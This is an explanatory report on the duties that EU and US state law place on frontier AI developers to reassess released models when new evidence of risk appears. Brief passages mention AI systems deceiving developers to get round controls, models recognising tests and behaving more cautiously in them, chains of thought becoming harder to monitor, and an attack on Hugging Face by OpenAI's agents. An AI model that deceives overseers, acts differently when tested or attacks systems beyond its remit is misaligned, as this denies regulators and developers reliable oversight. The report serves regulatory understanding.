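# Duties to reassess AI models already on the market when new evidence of risk appears

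## What are these duties, and who owes them?

Companies that develop the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Several laws now give those companies duties that continue after release. The European Union's AI Act binds any company that makes a general-purpose model available in the EU, wherever the company is based. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws for the largest models. A voluntary EU code and the companies' published safety policies contain much of the detail.

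Suppose a company began selling a model in January, after its tests found that the model gave a novice no useful help with making a biological weapon. In September, a university group publishes a study showing that the company's testers used weak prompts and no outside tools. With better prompts and a few tools, the same model gives help close to an expert's. The company has not altered the model since January, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has come to harm. Whether the company must now repeat its tests, and whom it must tell, depends on which instruments apply to it and what triggers a duty under each one.

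### What can start a duty

Four things can trigger a duty to act: new evidence about an unchanged model, a change to the model, a harmful event, or a scheduled date. Outsiders can check whether any of the last three has occurred. New evidence is harder to use as a trigger because someone has to judge how strong it is, which may be why the American state laws rely mostly on the other three.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires a developer to publish a transparency report, a short public document about a model, when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI legislation, reproduces the enacted text. New evidence such as the university study does not require a new report, because it is neither a new model nor a modified one. The EU's Code of Practice does cover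 the study, because a company that has signed it must update its assessment once it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risk no longer holds.

Suppose instead that the study never appears, and that in September the company trains the model further so that it can operate a computer for hours unattended. Because this changes the model, the Californian duty may well apply. Much depends on the word "substantially". The statute does not define it, but requires a large developer to describe in its own safety framework how it decides when a modification is big enough to need a new report.

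A harmful event would be a deadly attack in which someone used the model. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which it defines as any of four events. Three require actual death, injury or other harm. The other is a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Such deception does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit it. The study of weapons assistance fits none of the four, however alarming its result. A duty that depends on incidents will usually start only after the damage that a reassessment might have prevented.

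Other duties recur on a schedule, so they have the advantage of not depending on an event. A large developer in California must review its safety framework at least once a year. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. But the yearly review concerns the company's general policy, and the quarterly summary concerns use inside the company, so a developer could complete both on time without ever reopening its assessment of the model that the university group examined.

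### Providers, developers and the companies downstream

The EU and the American states use different words for the same companies. In the AI Act, a *provider* is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. *Placing on the market* means making the model available in the EU for the first time. A *downstream provider* builds someone else's model into its own AI system, and a *deployer* uses an AI system in its own work. If a software firm builds a laboratory assistant on the model in the example and a hospital buys it, the firm is a downstream provider and the hospital is a deployer. Chambers and Partners' *The EU AI Act and General-Purpose AI* points out that most of the obligations fall on model providers.

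The state laws call the company a *developer*, and California uses "deploy" in a different sense from the EU's "deployer". In California, a developer deploys a frontier model by making it available to a third party, which is close to what the EU calls placing on the market. Giving outsiders access mainly so that they can develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment, so a developer can have an independent laboratory test a model without triggering the duties that apply on release.

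The size of the training run determines which duties a company owes. Developers measure it in floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs during training. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* summarises the Act's test for a general-purpose model as significant generality, competence at a wide range of distinct tasks, and suitability for building into other systems. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025), the European Commission's guidelines add a working threshold, treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language.

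That figure only brings a company into the wider group of providers the Act covers. The duties that matter most for reassessment belong to providers of general-purpose AI models *with systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold.

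The American threshold is ten times higher. California defines a *frontier model* as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. Anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model is a *frontier developer*. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same two figures. New York's law applies only to frontier models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, a condition any widely sold model will meet.

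SB 53 puts some duties on all frontier developers and others only on large ones, as defined by revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A company with little revenue and a very large model must report incidents and publish a basic transparency report, with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It need not publish a safety framework or summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. The EU presumption has no revenue test, so a company whose model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train is under the heavier EU duties whatever its revenue, but outside all three state laws.

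The laws also differ in the harms they are about. *Catastrophic risk*, in the state laws, is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to take one of three forms:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
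- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. In the September study, the company would probably dispute whether the information was already accessible in this way.

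*Systemic risk* in the AI Act is wider than catastrophic risk. It covers risks that are specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, significantly affect the EU market, and can spread at scale. The effect on the market can come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Help with a biological weapon would count under either definition. A study showing that a model gradually manipulates voters over millions of conversations could be evidence of a systemic risk, but hardly of a catastrophic one, because no single incident kills 50 people or destroys $1 billion of property.

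### Which instruments bind

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds providers directly. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date, give information to downstream providers and have a copyright policy, with some exemptions for openly licensed models. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, who must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These risks include those that stem from the model's use, so the Article 55 duties cannot sensibly end at release. However, the article does not list the evidence that should make a provider reassess a model, or set a timetable for doing so.

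The Code of Practice fills that gap. Independent experts drafted it in a process with nearly 1,000 participants (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*), and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright address Article 53, and its third chapter, on safety and security, addresses Article 55. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as an "adequate voluntary tool" for providers to show that they comply with the Act, and states that signatories will have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty.

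However, the Code's statement of objectives says that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. So the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, could in principle find that a company had followed the Code and still breached Article 55. The arrangement is also provisional. Providers can rely on the Code until European standards come into effect, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

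In September 2026 the Commission's page listed 21 signatories of the Code as a whole, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with models above the systemic-risk threshold. xAI signed only that chapter. It has therefore accepted the same commitments on reassessing risk as OpenAI or Google, but it must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported when the first names came out that Meta had declined to sign. A year later, Meta was still missing from the Commission's list, as were the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek.

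These companies owe the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 as everyone else, but they lack an agreed way to show that they meet them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that a provider outside the Code must "demonstrate compliance through other means". The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest one such means, a gap analysis in which the provider compares its own measures with those in the Code. The Code therefore has some influence even on companies that refused to sign it, because it is the most readily available standard for comparison. But if a non-signatory read the September study and decided that it changed nothing, the AI Office would have to argue from the general wording of Article 55, whereas against a signatory it could cite a specific written commitment.

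The state laws are ordinary statutes, binding within their scope, and they are very similar. New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an overhauled one on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the overhauled version closely tracks California's law in many respects. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) singles out one significant step beyond the other two states' laws, a duty to hire an independent auditor. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) considers the three statutes together a de facto national standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in those states anyway.

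It is uncertain whether that standard will last. An executive order of December 2025 directed the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that Congress had passed no statute overriding those laws. The leading proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, the three subjects that make up most of the state laws. Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, has since called for a version that would let more protective state laws stand.

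Company safety frameworks, which set out how a developer assesses and limits severe risks across its models, began as voluntary documents. SB 53 now requires every large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with one. If a company's framework promises to re-test released models, the state can therefore enforce that promise. The statute prescribes the topics that the framework must cover but leaves most of the substance to the company, so two developers under the same law can have quite different duties after release.

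### From when, and for which models

As of December 2026, the EU rules and California's law are in force. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Date | What begins | Whom it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties under Articles 53 and 55 | Providers of models placed on the EU market from this date |
| 1 January 2026 | California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with further duties for large ones |
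| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of the EU duties | Providers already under the duties |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with models in New York, with further duties for large ones |
| 1 January 2027 | Illinois's SB 315, except the framework and audit | Frontier developers, with further duties for large ones |
| 2 August 2027 | End of the EU's transitional period | Providers of models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 |
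| 1 January 2028 | Illinois's framework duty and yearly audit | Large frontier developers |

The Commission could not enforce the EU duties in their first year, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes as a grace period in which providers could work with the AI Office. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model or order a recall.

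The transitional period determines which older models the EU duties currently cover. Under Article 111(3) of the Act, providers of general-purpose models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to take "the necessary steps" to comply. The 2026 amendments to the Act left that paragraph unchanged, according to the consolidated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, although they reworded the paragraph on high-risk systems and added one on synthetic content.

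Very similar models can therefore face different duties. If the company in the example first offered its model in Europe in September 2025, Article 55 applies to it now. If it did so in July 2025, then on the ordinary reading of Article 111(3) it has until August 2027 to comply, and the Act does not require it to act on the university study before then. Continuing to sell the model does not bring that deadline forward, because placing on the market means the *first* making available. The EU duties do not yet apply to the models that have been in use longest, about which outsiders have had the most time to gather evidence. Providers will probably have withdrawn some of these models by August 2027.

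Updates complicate the compliance deadlines. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* sets out two straightforward cases. If a company placed both the original model and the modified version on the market before 2 August 2025, it has until 2027 to bring both into compliance. If it placed both on the market after that date, both must comply from the start. The difficult case is an original placed on the market before that date and updated after it. The deadline then depends on whether the law treats the update as a new model or as a further stage in the life of the old one.

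California's framework and incident duties apply to a developer's frontier models regardless of when it released them. If a model released in early 2025 took more than 10^26 operations to train and causes a critical safety incident today, its developer must report the incident to the state, although Article 55 may not yet require the developer to report it to the AI Office.

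## What new evidence obliges an EU provider to look again?

Article 55(1) of the AI Act does not mention reassessment. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the text, which requires providers to evaluate these models with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". Testing methods improve, so an evaluation that met the standard in January may fall below it in September. Still, a provider could argue that one thorough assessment that considers foreseeable use satisfies the article. Legislators have not settled the point, since the wording is the same as at adoption, according to *Article 55*, a copy that its publisher checked against the EU's official consolidated text.

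The position is clearer for companies that signed the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), which sets out the principle that providers should assess systemic risks continuously throughout a model's life. Under Measure 7.6 of the Safety and Security chapter, a signatory must update its Model Report, the document in which it justifies a model's risks to the AI Office, if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the justification "has been materially undermined". It must then also repeat the full risk assessment, although it can keep any earlier parts that are still appropriate.

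### What the wording of the test means

The test concerns the company's justification, which new evidence can undermine even if the conclusion is true. Suppose the company in the earlier example told the AI Office that its model was acceptable because it gave novices no useful help with a biological weapon. The university study removes that reason. The risk may still be acceptable because the company's filters would block nearly all such requests, but that is a different argument, which the company has to make in an updated report and support with evidence.

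Other parts of the Code set a higher bar than Measure 7.6. For example, a model stops counting as a "safe reference model", a benchmark for judging other models, once there are reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are *not acceptable*. Under Measure 7.6, it is enough that the evidence the provider holds, published or unpublished, has seriously weakened the case for accepting the risks.

The Code's glossary does not define "reasonable grounds to believe", but lawyers usually take such wording to mean more than a suspicion and less than proof. The word "reasonable" suggests an objective standard, under which the AI Office would ask what a careful provider would conclude from the same information. On that reading, a company that has read the university study has reasonable grounds, even if its managers were not convinced by it.

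The Code does not define "materially" either, but Measure 4.1 helps clarify it. When a signatory decides that a risk is acceptable, the measure requires it to leave a safety margin that allows for, among other things, *under-elicitation*, which means that testers failed to draw out everything the model could do. A provider can therefore respond to a slightly worse result by pointing out that its margin already allowed for one. For example, if its report assumed that the model's true score might be ten points above the measured score, a study that finds a score five points higher does not undermine the justification. The university study found help close to an expert's where the company had found none, and a safety margin is very unlikely to cover a difference that large.

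The European Commission has published little that would narrow these phrases. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) covers a different part of the Code, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It interprets that part from its ordinary wording, context and purpose, and gives providers a detailed checklist. The Commission does not appear to have published anything similar on Measure 7.6. Its guidelines on the Act itself are not binding, as the Commission acknowledges in its FAQ, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

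Two of the Code's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its principles, support a low threshold for looking again. One calls for an interpretation focused on the purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The other stresses the precautionary principle where scientific data are too scarce or too poor for a complete assessment. A recital on proportionality weighs against a low threshold, since it matches the degree of scrutiny to the size of the risk and lets providers avoid repeating assessments that remain appropriate. However, it supports doing a smaller reassessment more than it supports doing none.

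### The five examples in Measure 7.6

Measure 7.6 gives five examples of reasonable grounds. The list is open, so evidence that matches none of them can still meet the test.

**A condition that the provider listed has been met.** Measure 7.2(2) requires providers to state in every Model Report the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The company in the example might have written that its justification would fail if an independent trial showed that more than a fifth of novices could complete a laboratory planning task with the model's help. If such a trial then finds that a third of novices can, the company will find it very hard to argue that the justification still holds, because it chose the condition before it knew the result.

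A vague condition in the provider's report adds nothing to the general test, and it spares the provider from committing itself in advance. For example, if the condition is "significant new information about the model's biological capabilities", nobody can tell whether it has been met without first deciding what is significant, and the provider will make that decision. Providers have an obvious reason to prefer vague conditions, because a precise one can oblige them to redo costly work at an awkward moment.

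Providers should usually be able to set precise conditions. Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Evidence that the model has reached the next tier is a natural condition to list. The AI Office receives the full Model Report and could press a provider to replace a vague list. Outsiders cannot, because the summary that signatories may have to publish need only describe the assessment results and the safeguards in general terms. The university group's evidence might meet a listed condition without the group knowing that the condition existed.

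**The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed, or will.** *Affordances* are what a model's surroundings allow it to do, such as using tools, drawing on more computing power or controlling equipment. The Code's examples of such changes include further training, additional tools and more computation at the time of use. If the company connects its January model to a web browser and a program for designing DNA sequences in June, it has changed the model's affordances without altering its internal parameters. Whether such a change creates a new model in law is a separate question. Someone other than the provider can also make the change. For example, an outside programmer may publish software that lets the model complete a long task it could not manage before, by working through it in many small steps.

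**People use the model differently.** Suppose the company assessed its model as a writing and research assistant, and a year later several water utilities have built it into the systems that control their pumps. A mistake or a hostile instruction now carries a different kind of risk, although the model has not changed. A rise in the number of users may also matter, since the Code lists the number of users among the sources of systemic risk. Providers may learn of such changes late, because their customers, and those customers' own customers, decide how the model is used.

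**A serious incident or near miss has occurred.** In a near miss, a serious incident could have happened but did not. If someone follows the model's instructions to grow a dangerous pathogen, and police arrest him before he can release it, the provider has a ground for reassessment even though nobody fell ill. This ground also covers incidents involving a "similar model".

As written, the example covering incidents and near misses is the broadest. For reviews of a company's safety framework, the Code counts only incidents and near misses that are likely to indicate that a model's risks are unacceptable. Measure 7.6 has no such qualification. Read literally, it requires reassessment after any near miss with any similar model, which might mean permanent reassessment for a model with hundreds of millions of users. Providers will reply that the opening words of the measure still apply, so an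 incident matters only if it materially weakens the justification. That reading seems more workable, but the text does not clearly require it.

**New developments cast doubt on the earlier assessment.** This example covers the university study. It has three parts:

- Developments may undermine the *external validity* of the provider's evaluations, which is their value as a guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Researchers might discover that the model recognises many of the tests and behaves more cautiously in them than it does with ordinary users.
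- The state of the art in evaluation may improve materially. A new way of prompting models, for instance, may reliably draw out abilities that older methods missed.
- The assessment may look materially inaccurate for some other reason. The company may have assumed that one step in making a weapon needs years of practice, and biologists may then show that a kit has made it easy.

None of these requires any change in the model, its use or its surroundings, only a change in what people know. Signatories owe the AI Office regular updates on their most capable models, but not where a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have stayed the same since the last report. New evidence may be the only thing that starts a reassessment of such a model, which could otherwise escape attention for a long time.

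Under the part on evaluation methods, as written, a better method is itself an example of reasonable grounds, even if nobody has yet applied it to the provider's model. A provider that learns of a much stronger technique for testing biological knowledge therefore could not simply wait for someone else to try it. The provider might reasonably start with a small trial and continue only if the scores differ from the old ones.

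The university study may also cast doubt on the company's compliance with the Code, which requires signatories to use state-of-the-art methods and match the skill of likely misusers when they test a model. If weak prompts and missing tools explain the January result, the original evaluation may have breached these requirements, and an honest update to the Model Report would have to explain this. A recital states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The drafters gave no such assurance for updating a Model Report, so a provider has one more reason to decide that a critical study doesn't require an update.

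### Who has to look for the evidence

Measure 1.2 requires signatory providers to keep assessing a model throughout its life in three ways. They run lighter evaluations, often automated, at trigger points they set themselves. They take account of information about serious incidents. They also carry out post-market monitoring from when they place the model on the market until they retire it. If any of this gives them cause for concern, they must widen or deepen the assessment, or run the full process.

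Measure 3.5 governs the monitoring. Its stated purposes include finding out whether a risk could have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update, so it supplies the evidence for Measure 7.6. The provider must gather information about the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances and effects. If it runs products of its own that contain the model, it must monitor the model there as well. The measure then lists eleven methods as examples, among them:

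- feedback from users, and channels through which people can report problems anonymously
- bug bounties, which are payments to people who find and report flaws
- searches of software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for patterns of use
- support for scientific study of the model by universities, civil society, regulators or independent researchers
- analysis of logs of what goes into and comes out of the model, by techniques that protect privacy
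- monitoring of things outsiders cannot see, such as hidden *chains of thought*, the working that a model writes out before it answers.

Signatories must take these methods into account but need not adopt any particular one. Their monitoring must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A company that analyses millions of conversations and one that mostly waits for complaints could both claim to meet that standard.

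The AI Office has given some indication that it favours analysing how models are used after release. On 17 July 2026 it met the signatories in a taskforce that discusses how to apply the Code. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the office explained how such analysis can support monitoring and complement pre-release tests. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* goes further, concluding that providers must observe how people actually use their models. Measure 3.5 supports that conclusion in general, but it does not make log analysis compulsory. In late August the office sent providers its first formal requests for information, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists monitoring of models on the market among the subjects.

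Monitoring also has technical limits. A company that offers its model for download cannot log conversations on other people's computers, and copies stay in use after the company withdraws the model and its monitoring duty ends. Reading a model's chain of thought helps with monitoring only if the text is legible and reflects what the model is doing. According to the news outlet Rapporteur, the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about claims that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (as cited in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

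The company would probably learn of the university study through the scientific literature, but the Code has a gap here. Measure 3.1 requires signatories to gather information that is not tied to a particular model, by methods such as web searches, literature reviews and interviews with experts. However, this search is part of the risk analysis in a full assessment, and Measure 1.2 does not include it among the things providers do continuously. A company that searched the literature only during full assessments would find the study only after something else had triggered one.

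Measure 9.1 partly fills the gap. It requires signatories to review sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, incident databases and research papers, without tying this review to a full assessment. Its purpose is to find serious incidents, and the university study describes none. Still, a company whose staff read research papers for news of incidents would struggle to explain missing a prominent study of its own model's abilities. The general duty in Measure 3.5 to gather information about capabilities also covers the study, especially if one reads the Code in light of its purpose. Adding research papers to the list of monitoring methods would have been simpler.

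### Access for outside evaluators

Measure 3.5 requires providers to give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to a released model, because others are better placed to look for reasons to doubt a provider's judgement. Samwald and colleagues define these evaluators as people or organisations that do not depend on the provider financially, operationally or for management, and are otherwise free from its control in reaching their conclusions.

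The access covers the most capable version on the market for the risk in question, along with its chains of thought where these exist, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Some companies keep a "helpful-only" version, which they have not trained to refuse dangerous requests. Tests on this version show what the model could do for someone who found a way round the refusals. They are often more informative for judging whether a justification still holds than tests on the public version, which may show only that the model declines to answer. Outsiders cannot test the helpful-only version without the provider's cooperation.

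The provider decides which evaluators get access to its models. It must publish suitable criteria for assessing applications, but it can set different criteria, numbers of evaluators and security rules for each kind of access. It also makes the initial judgement of how many evaluators are adequate. It does not have to give access to a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model for the same risk. The AI Office has since held a workshop on how qualified and independent these evaluators should be, and published the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

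Evaluators who obtain access also receive some protection. The provider may use their results only to assess and mitigate the model's systemic risks, and may not train its models on the test material without the evaluators' express permission. It may not retaliate against them, by legal or technical means, for their tests or for publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the provider's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

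Under that procedure, the provider cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. If evaluators told a company their results on 1 September 2026, it could hold back their paper until about 13 October. The Code allows a longer delay where it is exceptionally necessary, for example where disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk. This exception is sensible for a paper that contains working instructions for causing harm. But it will most often be available for findings about weapons and cyberattacks, where outsiders most need to know that a provider's assessment was wrong. Evaluators could limit this problem by publishing their results without the method.

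Delaying publication does not postpone the provider's own duties. Under Measure 7.6, the time for updating the report runs from when the provider becomes aware of the grounds for doing so, which here is the day the evaluators tell it.

The Code's protection against retaliation seems to cover only evaluators the provider has admitted under Measure 3.5. If the university group in the example used an ordinary paid account, the Code would not clearly stop the company from closing that account for breach of its terms of use. The study would still count as evidence, because Measure 7.6 does not restrict where the grounds come from.

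### A result on another company's model

Suppose instead that the university group had tested a competitor's model and found that better prompts and a few tools raised the model's help from useless to nearly expert. The company in the example has read the study, and its own model scores about the same as the competitor's on public biology tests.

The Code defines a *similar model* as one "assumed to have materially similar capabilities, propensities, and affordances", based on the public and private information available to the signatory. The other model need not pose systemic risk itself, so a finding about a smaller, freely downloadable model can count. Measure 7.6 uses the term only for serious incidents and near misses, but it is not limited to the companies involved in them. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in 2026 could therefore be a ground for reassessment by any signatory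 with a similar model. Uuk reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they changed their risk assessments after their own incidents.

The university study involved no incident, so it can oblige the company to look again only if it counts as a development that casts doubt on the company's evaluations. That depends more on how similar the tests were than on how similar the two models are. If the company also used weak prompts and no tools, the study reveals a flaw in the company's method and makes its reassuring result much less reliable. If the company used strong prompts and a full set of tools in January, the study casts little doubt on that result.

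The company might reply that its model differs in ways that matter, perhaps because it removed dangerous biology from the training data. This could be a good answer, but the company can check it within days by running the published prompts on its own model. If it declined such a quick test, its belief that the model differs would be hard to call reasonable.

The glossary counts safe reference models, and the models that providers judge against them, as similar models. If a provider obtained lighter treatment for a new model by showing that it was no more dangerous than an older one, new evidence of risk from the older model is therefore relevant to both. If the older model loses its status as a reference, the provider has six months to find another or apply the full requirements to the new model.

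### A result that nobody has repeated

Early evidence of danger is often a single preprint. The Code requires the provider's own evaluations to be *reproducible*, meaning that others can obtain consistent results by the same methods, but outside evidence can give reasonable grounds without being reproducible, peer-reviewed or even published. The precautionary recital also makes it hard to insist on settled science first.

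At the other extreme, an anonymous post with a screenshot of an alarming answer would rarely be enough. Between the two, a provider can reasonably ask whether the study describes its method in enough detail to follow, how far the result exceeds the provider's safety margin, and how bad the harm would be if the result were right. A provider should take a thin study of biological weapons more seriously than a thin study of unreliable translation.

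The provider is also better placed than anyone to repeat the work, because it has the model, the version with the fewest safeguards and a staff of testers. That nobody has replicated a finding is a weak excuse if the provider has not tried. Measure 1.2 lets it deepen one part of its assessment without redoing everything. If it makes a serious attempt to reproduce the finding and fails, it can fairly conclude that its justification stands. It should record why, since Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment and to show them to the AI Office on request.

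The weakness of this step is that the lighter evaluations in Measure 1.2 need not meet the Code's standards of rigour and elicitation. The company in the example went wrong by using weak prompts and no tools. If it repeated those mistakes when trying to reproduce the university's result, it would fail and then dismiss a correct finding. A failed replication can therefore justify inaction only if it is at least as strong as the original study.

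### Avoiding the duty by not looking

A provider that never learns of the study arguably never "has" the grounds for an update, and the time for completing one starts only when the provider becomes aware. On a narrow reading, such a provider does not breach Measure 7.6, but it is still bound by the rest of the Code. A signatory that stopped monitoring, turned away all outside evaluators and read no research would breach Measures 1.2, 3.5 and 9.1, regardless of what its model could do.

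The more realistic danger is that a company will monitor too little. It could collect user feedback, open a reporting channel, admit two evaluators and call this monitoring appropriate. To show a breach, the AI Office would have to establish what adequate monitoring would have involved, which is harder than showing that a company failed to act on a study it had read. Under the Code, a company that monitors thoroughly will also have more work than one that doesn't, because it will find more reasons to redo its assessments.

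Outsiders can easily weaken this incentive. The university group can send its paper to the company's safety team and keep a record of the date, and the AI Office can forward any study it considers important. After that, the company cannot claim it didn't know about the evidence and has to argue about how strong it is.

A provider that has not signed the Code has more freedom, because only the general wording of Article 55 binds it. That wording covers risks from a model's use, which is a strong basis for requiring the provider to monitor incidents and how customers use the model. It less clearly requires the provider to search the scientific literature or give outsiders a version of the model without its safeguards.

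## What must an EU provider redo, how quickly, and whom must it tell?

For providers that signed the Code of Practice, Measure 1.2 sets out the procedure for a reassessment, and Measures 7.6 and 7.7 set most of the deadlines that Article 55 lacks. The provider repeats the full assessment it carried out before release, then gives the AI Office the results.

### The full assessment

The provider identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process from the start.

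In the first step, the provider must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and humans losing control of the model. It must also look for other risks, taking account of its own monitoring, incidents and near misses, and any relevant information from the AI Office. It then writes scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm. In January, the company in the example may have assumed that an attacker would only type questions into a chat window. It now needs a scenario in which the attacker connects the model to outside tools, as the university group did.

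Most of the work comes in the second step. The provider gathers general information about the risk, tests the model, works out how the harm might unfold, and estimates its probability and severity. The tests must meet the Code's full standards and show whether any safeguards the provider relies on withstand deliberate attempts to get round them. Samwald and colleagues suggest giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

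Qualified outside evaluators must normally test the model too. A provider can skip this step if it searched early and found nobody suitable, for instance after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. It must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The university group might qualify if it has proper information security and agrees to protect commercial secrets.

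A provider can keep whatever is still appropriate from earlier assessments, but the company may have to redo its work on cyberattacks as well as biology, because the study exposed a fault in the company's method. If the same team used equally weak prompts to test the model's hacking ability, that result is doubtful too, even though nobody has published a study of it. A flawed method will usually mean redoing more than a surprising finding about one subject would.

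In the third step, the provider compares the results with the acceptance criteria in its safety framework. A provider whose results don't meet the criteria could try to change them. Some frameworks contain *marginal-risk clauses*, under which a provider might alter its safety approach because competitors are releasing capable but potentially unsafe models. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

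### If the risk is no longer acceptable

Measure 4.2 allows a provider to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if the provider can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be, it must limit the model's availability as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

Limits on availability range from new licence terms or usage restrictions to withdrawing or recalling the model. Because the provider need only do what is "necessary", it can choose the mildest measure that makes the risk acceptable. The company might block detailed questions about pathogens from everyone except verified laboratories and leave the rest of the service unchanged. Its framework should already outline the safeguards for each tier of risk.

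The Code's glossary does not define withdrawal or recall, but the AI Act defines both for AI systems. Withdrawal means stopping further supply, and recall includes getting back or disabling what deployers already have. For a model that runs only on the provider's own computers, the two have nearly the same effect, because the provider can switch off access. If anyone can download the model, the provider can take down the files but cannot retrieve the copies people already have. Measure 4.2 therefore offers little help once a downloadable model turns out to be dangerous, so its provider needs a wider safety margin before release.

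The Code does not clearly settle whether the model can stay on sale during the reassessment. The text better supports the view that the old decision to accept the risk stands until the provider replaces it, since Measure 7.6 allows time for an update and does not mention suspension. One could also argue that the decision lapses when its justification fails, so the provider must suspend sales at once. Even on the first view, the provider cannot carry on as before, because Measure 4.2 already applies when an unacceptable result is foreseeable, and Measure 1.2 requires providers to adjust their safeguards continuously based on what they learn. If a quick test in the first week confirms the university's result, the company should restrict access then and not wait for the full assessment.

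### How long the provider has

When evidence prompts the update, the provider should complete it within "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds. The Code does not define this period. It also uses "should" here, which is weaker than the "will" used in most of its commitments.

Other parts of the Code give some idea of how much time is reasonable. If most evaluations need at least 20 business days, a provider will rarely finish a sound reassessment in less than a month. The normal interval between updates for a provider's most capable models is six months, and it would be odd if an urgent update could take longer than a routine one. Within that range, the principle of proportionality suggests that a provider should act faster on evidence about biological weapons than on evidence about a less severe risk. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety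 & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting asked the AI Office to issue ongoing guidance on how to comply with the Code, and the meaning of "reasonable" here is an obvious subject for it.

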